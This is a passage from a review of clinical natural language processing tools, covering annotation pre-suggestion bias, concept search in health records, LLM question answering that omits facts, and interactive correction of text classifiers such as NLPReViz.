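Researchers often judge active learning by how few labels a model needs to reach a given F1. This can understate the human effort, because the items that confuse a model are often long or ambiguous and take people longer to label. Suppose a model needs 1,000 randomly chosen sentences at 10 seconds each, or 2.8 hours of work. If active learning reduces that to 600 sentences but each takes 18 seconds, the work takes 3.0 hours, so the project loses time despite needing 40% fewer labels. People may also have to label sentences without seeing the rest of the note, which slowed down South's annotators, and they may have to wait while the model retrains.

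Active learning can still save time in practice. Andrade and colleagues cite an experiment by Kholghi and colleagues in which it cut annotation time by up to 35%, or 5.6 of 16 hours. A team can find out whether it will help by timing its own annotators on both kinds of sample.

The selected notes also make a poor test set. They contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than the hospital's records as a whole, so the tool's accuracy and the frequency of a condition in these notes do not apply to ordinary notes. A test set needs to be a random sample of the records, however the training notes are chosen.

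### How suggestions contaminate the reference standard

An annotator reviewing a pre-annotated note can leave a false suggestion in place or fail to add a term that the software missed. Finding missed terms requires reading the unmarked text as carefully as if there were no suggestions, which removes much of the time saved.

Suppose that 100 notes contain 500 mentions of bleeding. A tool flags 450 passages, of which 400 are correct, so its recall is 0.80 and its precision 0.89. The annotators check every suggestion, delete the 50 wrong ones and add nothing. Their reference set now lacks the 100 mentions the tool missed, but a reader who spot-checks the 400 it contains will find no error.

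If the team scores the tool against this set, its recall is 400/400, or 1.00. Suppose a better tool flags 500 passages and gets 475 right. It finds 380 of the 400 mentions in the reference set and 95 of the 100 that are missing from it. The scoring counts those 95 as false alarms.

| | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
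| Tool that made the suggestions | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Better tool | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The worse tool wins by ten points. If annotators do add some of the missed items, the distortion shrinks. When they correct all the false suggestions, the suggesting tool's score is

measured recall = r / (r + (1 − r) × c)

where r is its true recall and c is the share of missed items that the annotators add. With r at 0.8, annotators who find half of the missed items still raise the measured recall to 0.89.

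The missing fifth of mentions will not be random, because a tool tends to miss particular wordings. A department with its own abbreviation for a bleed could disappear from a study almost entirely. If the tool retrains on the annotators' corrections, it will treat each mention they overlooked as an example of text to ignore.

Real annotators fall somewhere between adding nothing and adding everything, and the evidence from the 2010s is mixed. Gobbel and colleagues argue that RapTAT introduced no bias, because its suggestions agreed about as well with the assisted reviewers' labels as with the reference standard. If reviewers had accepted all the suggestions, the agreement with their labels should have been higher. This is reasonable evidence that reviewers didn't accept everything, but an overall score could hide a few concepts that they regularly overlooked. Gobbel and colleagues also found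 that assisted reviewers agreed with each other more (0.89) than manual reviewers did (0.85). That could mean the assisted reviewers did better work, or that they left the same wrong suggestions in place.

South's de-identification results show both kinds of error. BoB often mistook medical terms that contain a person's name, such as "Foley catheter", for people. Annotators deleted most of BoB's false names but not all, and their precision for the names of patients, relatives, staff and others fell from 0.98 without suggestions to 0.78 with them, even when overlapping spans counted as correct. Their recall also fell, from 0.96 to 0.93, so they missed slightly more real names in the notes BoB had already marked.

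It is hard to tell from the final number of labels how many terms annotators missed. *MedLexSp* (2023) describes a Spanish project in which software marked 56,343 terms in journal abstracts and trial announcements, and 46,699 remained after human revision. For example, annotators removed "pain" where the software had also marked "headache", which in Spanish contains the word for pain. The 17% drop shows that they did not accept every suggestion, but not how thoroughly they searched the unmarked text.

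### Suggestions from language models

A language model can draft all the labels without training on local notes, so projects no longer need several batches of manual work before the suggestions become useful. The drafts also contain fewer obvious mistakes than BoB's, so annotators have less reason to stay alert.

Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Registrar*, tested whether such drafts influence experts. Two pathologists filled in structured forms for 893 surgical pathology reports, starting from values that a language model had extracted. For 196 of the reports, they also completed the forms without the draft. Agreement (kappa) differed between the two conditions by a mean of 0.015 and a median of zero. The researchers conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

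This is encouraging for forms of this type. The comparison covered 41 categorical fields, such as tumor grade. The finding may not carry over to span annotation, because an unmarked phrase in a long progress note is harder to see than an empty field on a form. The same two people also labeled the same reports in both conditions, so anything they remembered would have made the results more alike. A more direct test would count how often a pathologist accepted a wrong draft value but entered the right one without the draft. Whether the drafts influenced the pathologists matters for the study's main result, because the model's accuracy of 92.0% depends on labels they made with the drafts in view.

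Some projects have people check only what the model flags. *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles on precision oncology* describes this method for selecting research articles, not patient notes. The team revised its instructions until the model found every relevant article in a tuning set, and people then checked only the articles the model selected. This cut the workload by about 80%. In validation, however, recall fell to 85.71%, so people never saw about one in seven relevant articles.

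A final check by a senior annotator does not solve the problem if that person works from the same pre-annotated text. *A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* (2025) reports that an experienced annotator revised all 2,000 documents after earlier annotators had worked with suggestions from models that were retrained during the project. Such a revision makes the labels more consistent, but the reviser still has to search the unmarked text for anything the earlier annotators missed.

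### Countermeasures and what they cost

The most reliable safeguard is a blind sample, a random set of notes that two people label independently without seeing any suggestions. A third person then settles their differences. Comparing these labels with the assisted ones for the same notes shows how many items the assisted annotators missed. In the bleeding example, a blind sample of 20 of the 100 notes would contain about 100 true mentions, and the assisted labels would include about 80 of them. The 95% margin of error on that 80% is roughly eight percentage points, and somewhat more if the misses cluster in a few notes.

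At the 2010 project's rate of 1.7 hours per note, those 20 notes would take about 33 hours, although a task with a single label should go much faster. Rare findings require far more reading. If only one note in 50 mentions the condition, a team has to read about 5,000 notes to collect 100 mentions. Sampling only from notes returned by a keyword search reduces the reading, but it leaves out patients whose notes use other words.

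Annotators working blind also miss things. In the training phase of South's de-identification project, one reviewer found 66% of the items in the reference standard, while seven reviewers together found 92%. But their combined labels also included more mistakes, so precision fell from 0.82 to 0.61. F1 was highest with two reviewers. Two reviewers and an adjudicator are therefore a sensible default, but more reviewers may be worth the expense where a missed item could reveal a patient's identity.

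A team that cannot label everything without machine suggestions can use them for the training data and label the test set without them. Errors in the training labels may still weaken the tool, but the team will see this in the test results. If the test set has to include suggestions, they should come from a different system than the one being tested, although two systems can miss the same unusual wording.

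Recording where each label came from takes almost no effort. eHOST stores the annotator and creation time with every label. If the export also shows which labels began as suggestions, later users can see how many terms people added themselves. A batch of long notes with no additions is worth checking again.

Software can also help people find relevant text without filling in any labels for them. Karamanis, Seal and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Language Processing in aid of FlyBase curators*, chose this design for curators who extract information on fruit fly genetics from research articles, because pre-filled templates would have turned their work into checking the software's output. The program listed the gene names in each section of an article and linked each name to its sentence. In a test with two curators and 30 articles, it made navigation about 58% more efficient than the "Find"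 function, even though it recognized only 61% of gene names. The study did not measure how much information the curators missed, and a list of links can draw attention away from passages that are not on it.

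## Searching patient records by word and by concept

Searching takes less preparation than annotation because the user doesn't have to label text or train a model. They type a term and read the passages that come back. Searching also saves time. *Using semantic search to reduce cognitive load in an electronic health record* (Tawfik, Kochendorfer and colleagues, 2011) reports a small early comparison in which physicians took an average of 140 seconds and 11 clicks with concept search, against 239 seconds and 35 clicks when they browsed the record. But a search also affects which notes the user never opens, and measuring what people miss as a result is harder than measuring their speed.

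### From a typed word to a medical concept

Word search, also called string search, works like the "Find" function in a browser. Concept search must first identify which medical concept the user means. Many tools do this with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a compendium of many medical vocabularies from the US National Library of Medicine that gives each concept a single code, whatever words express it.

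*Development and Empirical User-Centered Evaluation of Semantically-based Query Recommendation* (Hanauer, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a test version of EMERSE, a search engine that the University of Michigan's health system introduced in 2005. First, a program called MetaMap identifies the concepts in the query. The software keeps only medically relevant types of concept, so it drops "patients" from "patients with heart disease". It then adds synonyms for each remaining concept from UMLS and from a local collection of about 35,000 terms, which includes wordings that clinicians use but UMLS lacks. The team built this collection from sources such as past searches and the hospital coders' list of acronyms. Finally, the engine searches the notes for all these terms.

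The tool that Park and colleagues tested also finds misspellings by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another ("atriall" is one change away from "atrial"). It matches different forms of the same word by stemming, which reduces words to a common root.

SemEHR, a British system (Wu, Toti and colleagues, 2018), adds narrower concepts as well as synonyms to a search. A search for "liver disease" can bring in dozens of specific conditions. The software removes those that never occur in the records under study, and the researcher then reviews the rest. In a study of alcohol-related liver disease, for example, the researcher would keep only the conditions related to alcohol.

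SemEHR also sorts the mentions it finds by context. For each patient, it counts positive mentions, negated ones, historical or hypothetical ones, and those about someone else, such as a parent. A search for hepatitis C might show that a patient has 16 mentions, 15 of them positive and one about a relative. Clicking on a number opens the notes with those mentions highlighted.

Many search engines then rank the results. EMERSE's test version used a standard formula that adds up a score for each concept the query and the document share:

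score = (1 + ln(1 + ln c)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × L) × ln((N + 1) / n)

Here c is the number of times the concept appears in the document under any of its names, L is the document's length divided by the average length, N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the concept. A note of average length with eight mentions scores 2.1 times as high as one with a single mention. This scoring works well for finding notes that are mainly about a condition. But an old discharge letter that mentions a bleed once will rank low, and a user who reads only the first page of results will miss it.

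### Four mentions of stroke

One question in the trial by Park and colleagues was whether a patient had a history of stroke. The notes contained four relevant phrases: "does not look like she has a stroke", "No TIA or CVA", and "No CVA" twice. A word search for "stroke" finds only the first, "TIA" finds one, and "CVA" finds three. Users with word search also tried "neurological", "history" and "infarction", none of which appears in the four phrases. Users with concept search typed "stroke", found all four, and tried nothing else.

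All four mentions are negated, so a tool that hid negated mentions would have returned nothing. The user could not tell whether the doctors had ruled out a stroke or had never written about one. SemEHR avoids this problem by showing separate counts, so the user can distinguish "0 positive, 4 negated" from "0 positive, 0 negated".

The example also shows that the right breadth for a search depends on the question. A transient ischemic attack (TIA) is not a stroke, because its symptoms pass without lasting damage. An emergency doctor reviewing a patient's history wants to see both, but a researcher counting strokes would have to remove the TIAs.

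### When expansion adds noise

In the EMERSE experiment, the average query grew from 2.5 terms to 30.5. One participant typed "mono, enlarged spleen" to find patients with infectious mononucleosis, and the software expanded this to 19 terms. Some were clearly useful, such as "splenomegaly", "mononucleosis" and "epstein-barr". But the list also contained "monocyte", a type of white blood cell that laboratories count in routine blood tests. Another term, "ebstein", matches a misspelling of Epstein but is also the name of a congenital heart defect.

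Hanauer and colleagues had 33 regular EMERSE users, nearly half of them coordinators or managers of clinical studies, run five searches on about 96,000 de-identified documents. Participants searched without query expansion until they were satisfied, then switched it on and compared the results. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the improvement at 1.25 on average and the relevance of the added terms at 1.52. They said they could have thought of only some of these terms themselves, and 28 said they would absolutely want the feature in EMERSE.

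These are opinions about the results, because the researchers had no list of the documents each search should have found. Participants also always used expansion second, after they had spent time on the problem. Some worried about false positives and wanted to choose which terms to include.

*Developing a Semantically Based Query Recommendation for an Electronic Medical Record* (Wu, 2023) later analyzed the search logs and offered some explanation for the ratings. Participants barely changed their own queries, so the improvement they perceived probably came from the automatic expansion. The analysis also measured how much the top ten results varied between participants. A negative change in the table means that expansion led different people to more similar documents. The ratings are the same as those above, converted to a scale from 1 to 5.

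| Search task | Difficulty | Change in variation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concussion after a car accident | medium | −17.2% | 4.24 |
| Noninvasive breast cancer (DCIS) | low | +10.3% | 3.94 |
| Smokers with post-traumatic stress disorder | medium | −7.5% | 4.42 |
| Herbal supplements taken for weight loss | high | +3.3% | 4.09 |
| Mononucleosis with enlarged spleen | medium | −20.1% | 4.55 |

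Expansion helped least with DCIS, where the obvious abbreviation already worked and related terms such as "breast cancer" could only add less relevant results. It also helped little with the herbal supplements, because adding synonyms can't limit a search to patients who took a supplement to lose weight. One participant kept finding people who had started supplements because they had lost weight instead.

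Ratings were higher on tasks where results converged (the correlation was −0.85), but there were only five tasks. Results can also converge without being accurate, since 33 people who receive the same list all miss the same documents. Wu recommends letting users control expansion or having the software use it only for searches where it is likely to help.

### Does concept search produce better answers?

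Park and colleagues could address this question more directly because they knew the correct answers to their test questions. They created records for three fictional patients, each with 20 documents, and wrote ten questions about each patient. In a three-way crossover design, every participant worked through all three patients, one without a search function, one with word search and one with concept search. Each participant's randomly assigned group determined the order of the search functions.

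| | No search | Word search | Concept search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.8% | 83.7% | 88.1% |
| Minutes per patient | 20.2 | 17.0 | 17.9 |
| Answers for which participants searched | n/a | 83.7% | 95.1% |
| Search terms per answer | n/a | 3.51 | 2.05 |

Both kinds of search saved time compared with scrolling through the record, but only concept search improved accuracy. The evidence for that improvement is weaker than it first appears, because the study used a significance threshold of P = .10 instead of the usual .05. Concept search was more accurate than word search (P = .02) and scrolling (P = .08), but the second result would not count as significant in most medical studies. A simple correction for three comparisons would raise the .02 to .06.

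Word search matched only whole words, so "anticoag" did not find "anticoagulant", although it would in most browsers. Several participants complained about this, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have lowered accuracy. The trial therefore compares concept search with an unusually strict form of word search.

The researchers recruited 60 people, of whom 44 completed the tasks. They excluded nine of these, two because of corrupted data and seven because they had done the tasks incorrectly, for instance by using the wrong search function, which left 35 in the analysis. Excluding those seven makes the comparison cleaner, but a usability study needs to include people who pick the wrong function. The three groups started with 20 people each and ended with 7, 13 and 15, and the researchers used weighting to correct for this imbalance. Sixteen of the 35 were medical students.

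Canon Medical Research Europe developed the concept search and employed two of the paper's four named authors. One of those employees and a researcher the company had sponsored decided which answers were correct. These ties do not invalidate the result, but an independent trial that included ordinary word search would be more convincing.

One participant called the search "very clever and thorough" but complained that it could return 100 results. Still, 76% of respondents thought that irrelevant results did not greatly reduce its usefulness. Another participant felt they were no longer focusing on the case but "just looking for words". Many thought that search should supplement reading the notes, especially when a doctor needs an overview of the patient.

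Even with concept search, participants lost about 12% of the marks, although every answer was in the notes and they had unlimited time. Twenty documents are few enough to read in full, which helps explain why people without search did so well. Scrolling would probably work much worse in a record with hundreds of notes.

### What users thought of other search tools

Most user tests of research search tools collected ratings and comments without measuring what people missed. These tests are still useful for finding out where users get stuck and how much users differ.

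NLP-PIER, a search tool for researchers at the University of Minnesota, offers both full-text search and search by UMLS concept. *Usability Evaluation of NLP-PIER* (Hultman, McEwan and colleagues, 2017) reports a test with 11 clinical researchers. Full-text search had a mean SUS score of 69.4 and concept search 66.1, both close to the customary average of 68. But participants disagreed widely about concept search, whose scores had a standard deviation of 32.4, compared with 19.8 for full-text search. For example, seven scores near 90 and four near 24 would give roughly the mean and spread for concept search. In interviews, however, all 11 said NLP-PIER was easy to use.

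The short paper mentions "a number of usability challenges" without listing them. According to *NLP-PIER 2.0* (2020), the university redesigned the tool "from the ground up" after user testing and released the new version in 2019.

In *A User-Centered Evaluation of a COVID-19 Intelligent Query System (COVID-IQS)*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues observed 12 researchers using a search tool for COVID-19 research papers between November 2020 and February 2021. The mean SUS score was 69.4, but the scores fell into two groups, with nine researchers giving a mean of 80.3 and three giving a mean of 36.7. The three who gave low scores seemed to work more like managers, who wanted to find a few influential papers quickly and leave the detailed search to their teams.

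The researchers sorted the problems into four groups:

- Different users needed different things. Some wanted only established findings, while others looked for new ideas in preprints.
- Functions did not work as people expected. Users could save papers but could not group or annotate them.
- The display made information hard to follow. The software extracted key sentences from each abstract, but they made little sense out of context, so the team decided to highlight them within the abstract instead.
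- The software had programming errors. After a search by article number, the search box showed a different number from the one the user had entered.

The last problem is small but matters for safety, because users cannot judge the results without seeing what they searched for. The test also left out concept search by keyword, partly because the system responded too slowly.

EMERSE did better with users. *Design, Implementation, and Usability of the Electronic Medical Record Search Engine* (2023) reports a three-phase study: interviews with site administrators, interviews with experienced users, and a test of basic tasks with newcomers. Participants rated the system "exceptionally high" on usability. They asked for better visual contrast, clearer cues about what was clickable, and a wider range of indexed notes. If the index leaves out letters from outside clinics, a search for "stroke" can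 return nothing even when one of those letters describes a stroke.

Research staff who recruit for clinical trials often use cohort query tools, which return a list of patients instead of passages. In *Sociotechnical feasibility of natural language processing-driven tools in clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, Idnay, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 60 clinical research staff try three of these tools for dementia trials. Criteria2Query turns eligibility criteria written in ordinary English into a database query. Users of i2b2 (from the same research program as the i2b2 challenges) and Leaf build the query by dragging items into place.

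Leaf scored highest for usability, followed by Criteria2Query, which lets users type in ordinary English, and then i2b2. Ratings also depended on users' computer skills and the order in which they tried the tools. Participants liked being able to modify the queries, which lets them correct a mistranslated criterion that would otherwise exclude patients without warning.

### Noticing what a search did not return

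Searchers have the most trouble noticing missed documents, because a list that lacks half of the relevant notes looks like a complete one. Medical knowledge only partly prevents this error, since the EMERSE participants admitted that they would not have thought of many of the added terms.

To measure what a search misses, researchers need another source of information about the same patients. Wu and colleagues checked SemEHR against blood test results. It found 94 of 100 patients with hepatitis C, and 21 of 23 patients with HIV in a random sample of 1,000. The HIV search combined two UMLS concepts. "HIV Pos" found 20 of the patients, but "HIV diagnosis" found only eight. A researcher who searched only for "HIV diagnosis", which sounds like a reasonable choice, would have missed 15 of the 23.

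In another test, the researchers trained a classifier to use the number of positive mentions to decide whether a patient had the disease. The paper's abstract gives an F1 of 93% for hepatitis C, but this is an average weighted towards the much larger group without a known infection. Among patients with hepatitis C, recall was 52% and F1 was 65%.

One way an interface can make omissions easier to find is to show the expanded list of terms and let the user edit it. A gastroenterologist who sees the list can tell at once that "monocyte" does not belong in a search for mononucleosis, and may notice that her department's abbreviation is missing.

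Counts for each variant also help users spot problems. Suppose a search for stroke shows 410 notes with "stroke", 260 with "CVA" and none with "infarct". Neurologists use "infarct" all the time, so the index probably lacks their notes or the search has a fault. A single total of 670 would hide this. An unexpectedly high count can also reveal an ambiguous abbreviation, such as "pat", which can stand for paroxysmal atrial tachycardia or "patient".

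Neither feature reveals a wording that nobody thought of. To find one, someone has to read notes that the search did not return. Suppose a search of 10,000 patients returns 400, of whom 360 have the condition. A researcher then reads the records of 300 randomly chosen patients from the other 9,600 and finds no missed cases. The upper 95% confidence limit on the share of missed cases among the 9,600 is about 3/300, or 1%. The search could therefore have missed up to 96 patients, and its recall could be as low as 360/456, or 0.79.

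Users find mistakes faster by checking a targeted sample of records than a random one. For example, they can check patients who take a drug for the condition but did not appear in the results. In the SemEHR study of liver disease, adding eight liver drugs to the search helped find more patients. A targeted sample cannot be used to estimate overall recall, but it can reveal wordings to add to the search.

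### Asking the record a question

Since 2025, hospitals have increasingly let clinicians type a whole question and receive a written answer. The software selects notes from the patient's record, and a language model reads them and writes the answer. Clinicians don't have to guess search terms, but they no longer see a list of results.

In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded, to the records of a Tokyo hospital. They found that it performed simple retrieval tasks almost perfectly but had difficulty with complex ones. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that several models running on local hardware answered questions about patients accurately but made some clinically significant errors.

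Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested how much nine models leave out when answering questions about a patient's history. They used a language model to generate questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, along with reference answers from the patient's earlier notes. Physicians checked these, and 508 questions remained. The 68 patients had a median of 400 notes each. The researchers scored each model by the share of facts in the reference answers that its own answers included.

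Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.78, which means it left out more than a fifth of the facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 reached 0.72. All three companies have since released newer models. The models rarely invented facts. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in their answers. Cahoon and colleagues conclude that omission is the main problem and may be more dangerous than hallucination.

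The score somewhat overstates the problem. Many questions have more than one reasonable answer, and when the researchers scored each response against the most favorable of several, recall rose by 0.12 on average. The score also counts a drug allergy the same as a minor detail. But some omissions clearly mattered. Asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini listed two episodes linked to alcohol but left out two later admissions with normal lipase, the enzyme doctors measure to diagnose the disease. That could mislead a doctor about the cause of the patient's new pain.

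How the software selects notes affects which facts it misses. The researchers compared five methods. The last two columns show how much recall fell when a question required facts from several places in the record, and when some of the evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back. A token is a word or part of a word, and 180,000 tokens are very roughly 135,000 English words.

| Selection method | Facts from several places | Older evidence |
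|---|---|---|
| Most recent notes, as many as the model can take | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Most recent notes, up to 180,000 tokens | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Passages that share words with the question | −0.14 | no significant drop |
| Passages similar in meaning to the question | −0.13 | no significant drop |
| Repeated searches directed by the model | −0.20 | no significant drop |

The first two methods cut off the oldest notes. When asked how doctors had managed a patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation, GPT 5.4 could not find the relevant note because it was too old to fit. The third and fourth methods are modern versions of word search and concept search. Selecting notes by meaning still consistently produced better recall than selecting them by shared words. It also matched or beat using recent notes, while processing 69% fewer tokens. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension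 for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) likewise found that selecting relevant notes worked better than giving the model the whole history.

Software that selects passages by meaning compares them numerically, without a list of synonyms, so it cannot show the user which terms it added. Some of the 19 terms for "mono, enlarged spleen" were wrong, but anyone could read them and see why.

Scout is an LLM-based search tool for patient records at Duke University's hospitals. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks over 11 months. In an earlier randomized crossover trial, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%, and answers were no less accurate and significantly more complete. Clinicians also miss facts when they search by hand, so a tool that omits some can still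 be an improvement.

Each claim in a Scout answer has a citation that opens the supporting note or data point. A manual review of 187 claims found no fabricated content. But citations cover only what the answer includes. If Scout reports no history of stroke, no single passage can prove that, and the user would need to know which notes Scout searched.

Users can see and set part of that scope. They choose a time range and can add structured data or records from other institutions. Until mid-2026 they could also search the patient's entire history, and 31.7% of tasks in May did so. Duke then phased out that option in favor of a two-year window. Searching the entire history had cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. The overall cost per task has since fallen sharply.

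A stroke from five years ago may still turn up in a search of the last two years of notes, because clinicians copy old diagnoses into new notes. In the Stanford benchmark, only 63 of the 508 questions depended on evidence more than 180,000 tokens back. But if nobody copied the diagnosis forward, the search will miss the original note, and the answer will be worded just as confidently.

A user who chooses a time range still cannot see which notes from that period the software passed to the model, or which facts in those notes the model left out of its answer. An interface could show how many notes were available, how many the model received and the date of the oldest one. It could also keep an ordinary search box beside the answer. A doctor who reads "no history of stroke" before giving a clot-dissolving drug could then search the full record for "stroke", "CVA" and "infarct" faster than Scout's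 median response time of 40 seconds.

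## Correcting a text classifier through its interface

A search returns passages that the user must interpret, while a text classifier classifies every document, so a researcher can count how many of 10,000 colonoscopies included a biopsy. Some of the classifications will be wrong. In the 2010s, clinicians usually labeled the training documents and NLP specialists built the model, and fixing its mistakes took more work from both. Interactive machine learning lets clinicians fix these mistakes on their own through a cycle of review, correction and retraining.

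### Review, feedback, retrain

NLPReViz, the colonoscopy tool that Trivedi and colleagues developed at the University of Pittsburgh, opens on a grid. Each row is a patient's record, and each of the 14 columns is a yes-or-no variable such as "biopsy". The cells show the model's predictions, blue for true and orange for false, with darker shades for higher probabilities. A question mark means the model has no clear answer or too few examples. Clicking a cell opens the full text and marks the cell with an asterisk, so users can see which predictions they have already viewed.

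The tool highlights the words in the text that count most towards true or false, using the same two colors. It grays out boilerplate such as headers and footers.

A "word tree" covers the whole collection. When the user types "biopsy", the tool draws all the sentences containing that word as one tree, with preceding words branching to the left and following words to the right. Common phrases appear in larger type. Clicking "hot" narrows the tree to "hot biopsy" and the grid to documents containing that phrase. Each word's color shows how many of those documents the model classifies as true.

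Users can give feedback by changing the label of a single document, highlighting a phrase that supports a label, or choosing a branch of the word tree and labeling every document under it at once. Labeling a whole branch is fastest, but it works only if the phrase means the same thing in every document. For example, a user who labels everything under "biopsy" as true will also label documents that say "no biopsy was taken" as true.

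A separate tab lists all the feedback before retraining. If the user has marked a record as true in one place and false in another, the tool shows both entries in red and returns an error message. Feedback that would undo an earlier correction appears in yellow, and the user can choose to let it override the old one. After retraining, the grid shows every changed prediction in bold, so the user can see whether correcting one report has altered the results for others. The warnings catch only contradictions, so a user who mislabels ten reports in the same way gets no warning.

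### How a highlighted phrase becomes training data

Each variable has its own support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier that gives every word a weight. To classify a report, the SVM adds up the weights of the words in it, plus a constant, and predicts true if the total is above zero. Training seeks the smallest weights that keep the true and false examples a set distance apart.

The model treats a report as a "bag of words", recording which words occur but not their order, so it represents "no polyp, biopsy taken" and "no biopsy, polyp taken" identically.

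A label alone doesn't tell the model which words justified it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, proposed that annotators also highlight their evidence, which they call a rationale. The software then makes a copy of the document without the highlighted words. The model should be less confident about this copy than about the original, which gives the training an extra constraint. For a document labeled true, it is:

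w · x − w · v ≥ μ

Here x is the original document as a list of word counts, v is the copy without the highlighted phrase, w is the list of weights, and μ is the required difference between the two scores. For a document labeled false, the original has to score at least μ lower than the copy. An ordinary SVM program can handle the constraint as one more training example, which Zaidan and colleagues call a pseudo-example:

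pseudo-example = (x − v) / μ

The training can violate any constraint at a cost, so one careless highlight does not dictate the result.

In a toy version with no constant and μ set to 1, the only training report reads "polyp, biopsy taken" and is labeled true. The smallest weights that give it a score of 1 are a third for each word, so "polyp" counts as much as "biopsy". A physician then highlights "biopsy taken". The copy without the highlighted words contains only "polyp", so the weights of "biopsy" and "taken" must add up to at least 1, and the weight of "polyp" drops to zero. The physician next labels a second report, "no biopsy", as false and highlights both words.

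| Word | Label only | After highlighting "biopsy taken" | After adding "no biopsy" as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyp | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| biopsy | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| taken | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| no | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both highlights were correct, but "biopsy" now has no weight. A third report, "no bleeding, biopsy taken", scores −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the model cannot classify it. More reports would partly restore the weights, but the underlying problem is that the model counts single words. Trivedi and colleagues note that their design could be extended to longer phrases, and a separate weight for "no biopsy" would solve this case.

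Zaidan and colleagues tested rationales on a model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. With 1,600 training reviews, highlighting rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, but it roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators they timed. Highlighting can still be a good use of time, because 800 reviews with highlights gave 89.3%, slightly better than 1,600 without. The rest of the text also matters, because models trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than models trained on full reviews without highlights.

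### What physicians did with NLPReViz

Trivedi and colleagues first watched four clinicians, plus one in a pilot session, think aloud as they used NLPReViz. The participants worked only on the "biopsy" variable, with 280 documents and a model trained on 30 others.

The users were accustomed to thinking in fixed rules, in which a phrase either means that there was a biopsy or doesn't, so they were unsure what to do with phrases that indicate a biopsy in most reports but not all. The only design change the researchers could suggest to make users more comfortable with this uncertainty was letting them refine the model over several rounds.

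People who aren't physicians also have this problem. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) asked nine psychology and human-computer interaction students to correct category labels that a computer had supposedly assigned to passages in a transcript. After reading explanations of the labels, five students implied that the program used probabilities, but participants still expected it to follow consistent rules.

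Users in the NLPReViz sessions also commonly forgot to clear the word tree's search filter, so the grid kept showing only the matching documents. A user who filters for "biopsy" and then checks the grid will not see reports that mention only "tissue samples", which a model trained on the word "biopsy" is most likely to miss. The tool displayed the number of matching documents below the word tree, but users had to leave that tab to read a report. A notice above the grid, such as "showing 60 of 280 documents", would be harder to overlook.

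The clinicians found the word tree a faster way to give feedback but worried about making errors without the full text in view. They also used its colors to check how the model treated different phrases, which the designers had not expected. Some asked for a way to mark a phrase as irrelevant when the model was using it as evidence. The clinicians were unsure how often to retrain the model and suggested a built-in test on hand-labeled documents kept out of training.

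In the later evaluation, *NLPReViz* (2018), nine physicians built and revised models for two variables, starting from as few as ten labeled documents. One variable was "biopsy", and the other concerned the appendiceal orifice, the opening of the appendix, which a doctor sees on reaching the far end of the colon.

| Variable | Final F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Appendiceal orifice | 0.78 to 0.91 | +13.26% to +29.90% |
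| Biopsy | 0.88 to 0.94 | −1.52% to +11.74% |

Most of these results are encouraging for a tool whose users needed no NLP training. But the range for "biopsy" begins below zero, so at least one model got worse after a physician worked on it. The loss was small, and the "biopsy" models probably had less room to improve, but physicians cannot detect such a loss from the grid, which shows changed predictions in bold whether they are right or wrong.

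### Incidental findings in trauma patients

The Pittsburgh group built its first tool for research on old records and its second for patient care. Trauma patients often have whole-body CT scans, which can reveal problems unrelated to the injury, from harmless kidney cysts to life-threatening lung nodules. Physicians on the trauma team read the radiology reports and copy these incidental findings into a handover note. The second tool, described in *Interactive NLP in Clinical Care* (Trivedi, Dadashzadeh and colleagues, 2019), highlights sentences likely to describe such findings. The group tested it with 15 physicians, nine of them residents.

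Two trauma physicians created the reference standard, using guidelines that covered lesions that might be malignant and aneurysms above a certain size, such as 4 cm for the abdominal aorta. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.73 in a first round of 128 reports. After they discussed their differences and revised the guidelines, it rose to 0.83 in a second round. The study used 694 reports from 130 hospital stays. Only 369 of the 20,738 sentences (1.8%) described an incidental finding.

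The tool shows all the reports from one stay on a single scrolling page, with predicted findings in yellow. Physicians right-click to add, remove or confirm a finding. The model is again a bag-of-words SVM. When a physician marks a phrase, the software uses the rationale method to create extra training text. It retrains the model whenever the physician opens the next patient, without a noticeable delay.

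Every participant started with the same model, trained on six patients, and reviewed as many others as possible in an hour. Patients with yellow highlights alternated with control patients, whose reports had none. The researchers kept a third of the data to test the models. Participants reviewed 29 patients on average, and their models improved considerably:

| Level | Initial precision | Initial recall | Initial F1 | Final precision | Final recall | Final F1 |
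|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Sections | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

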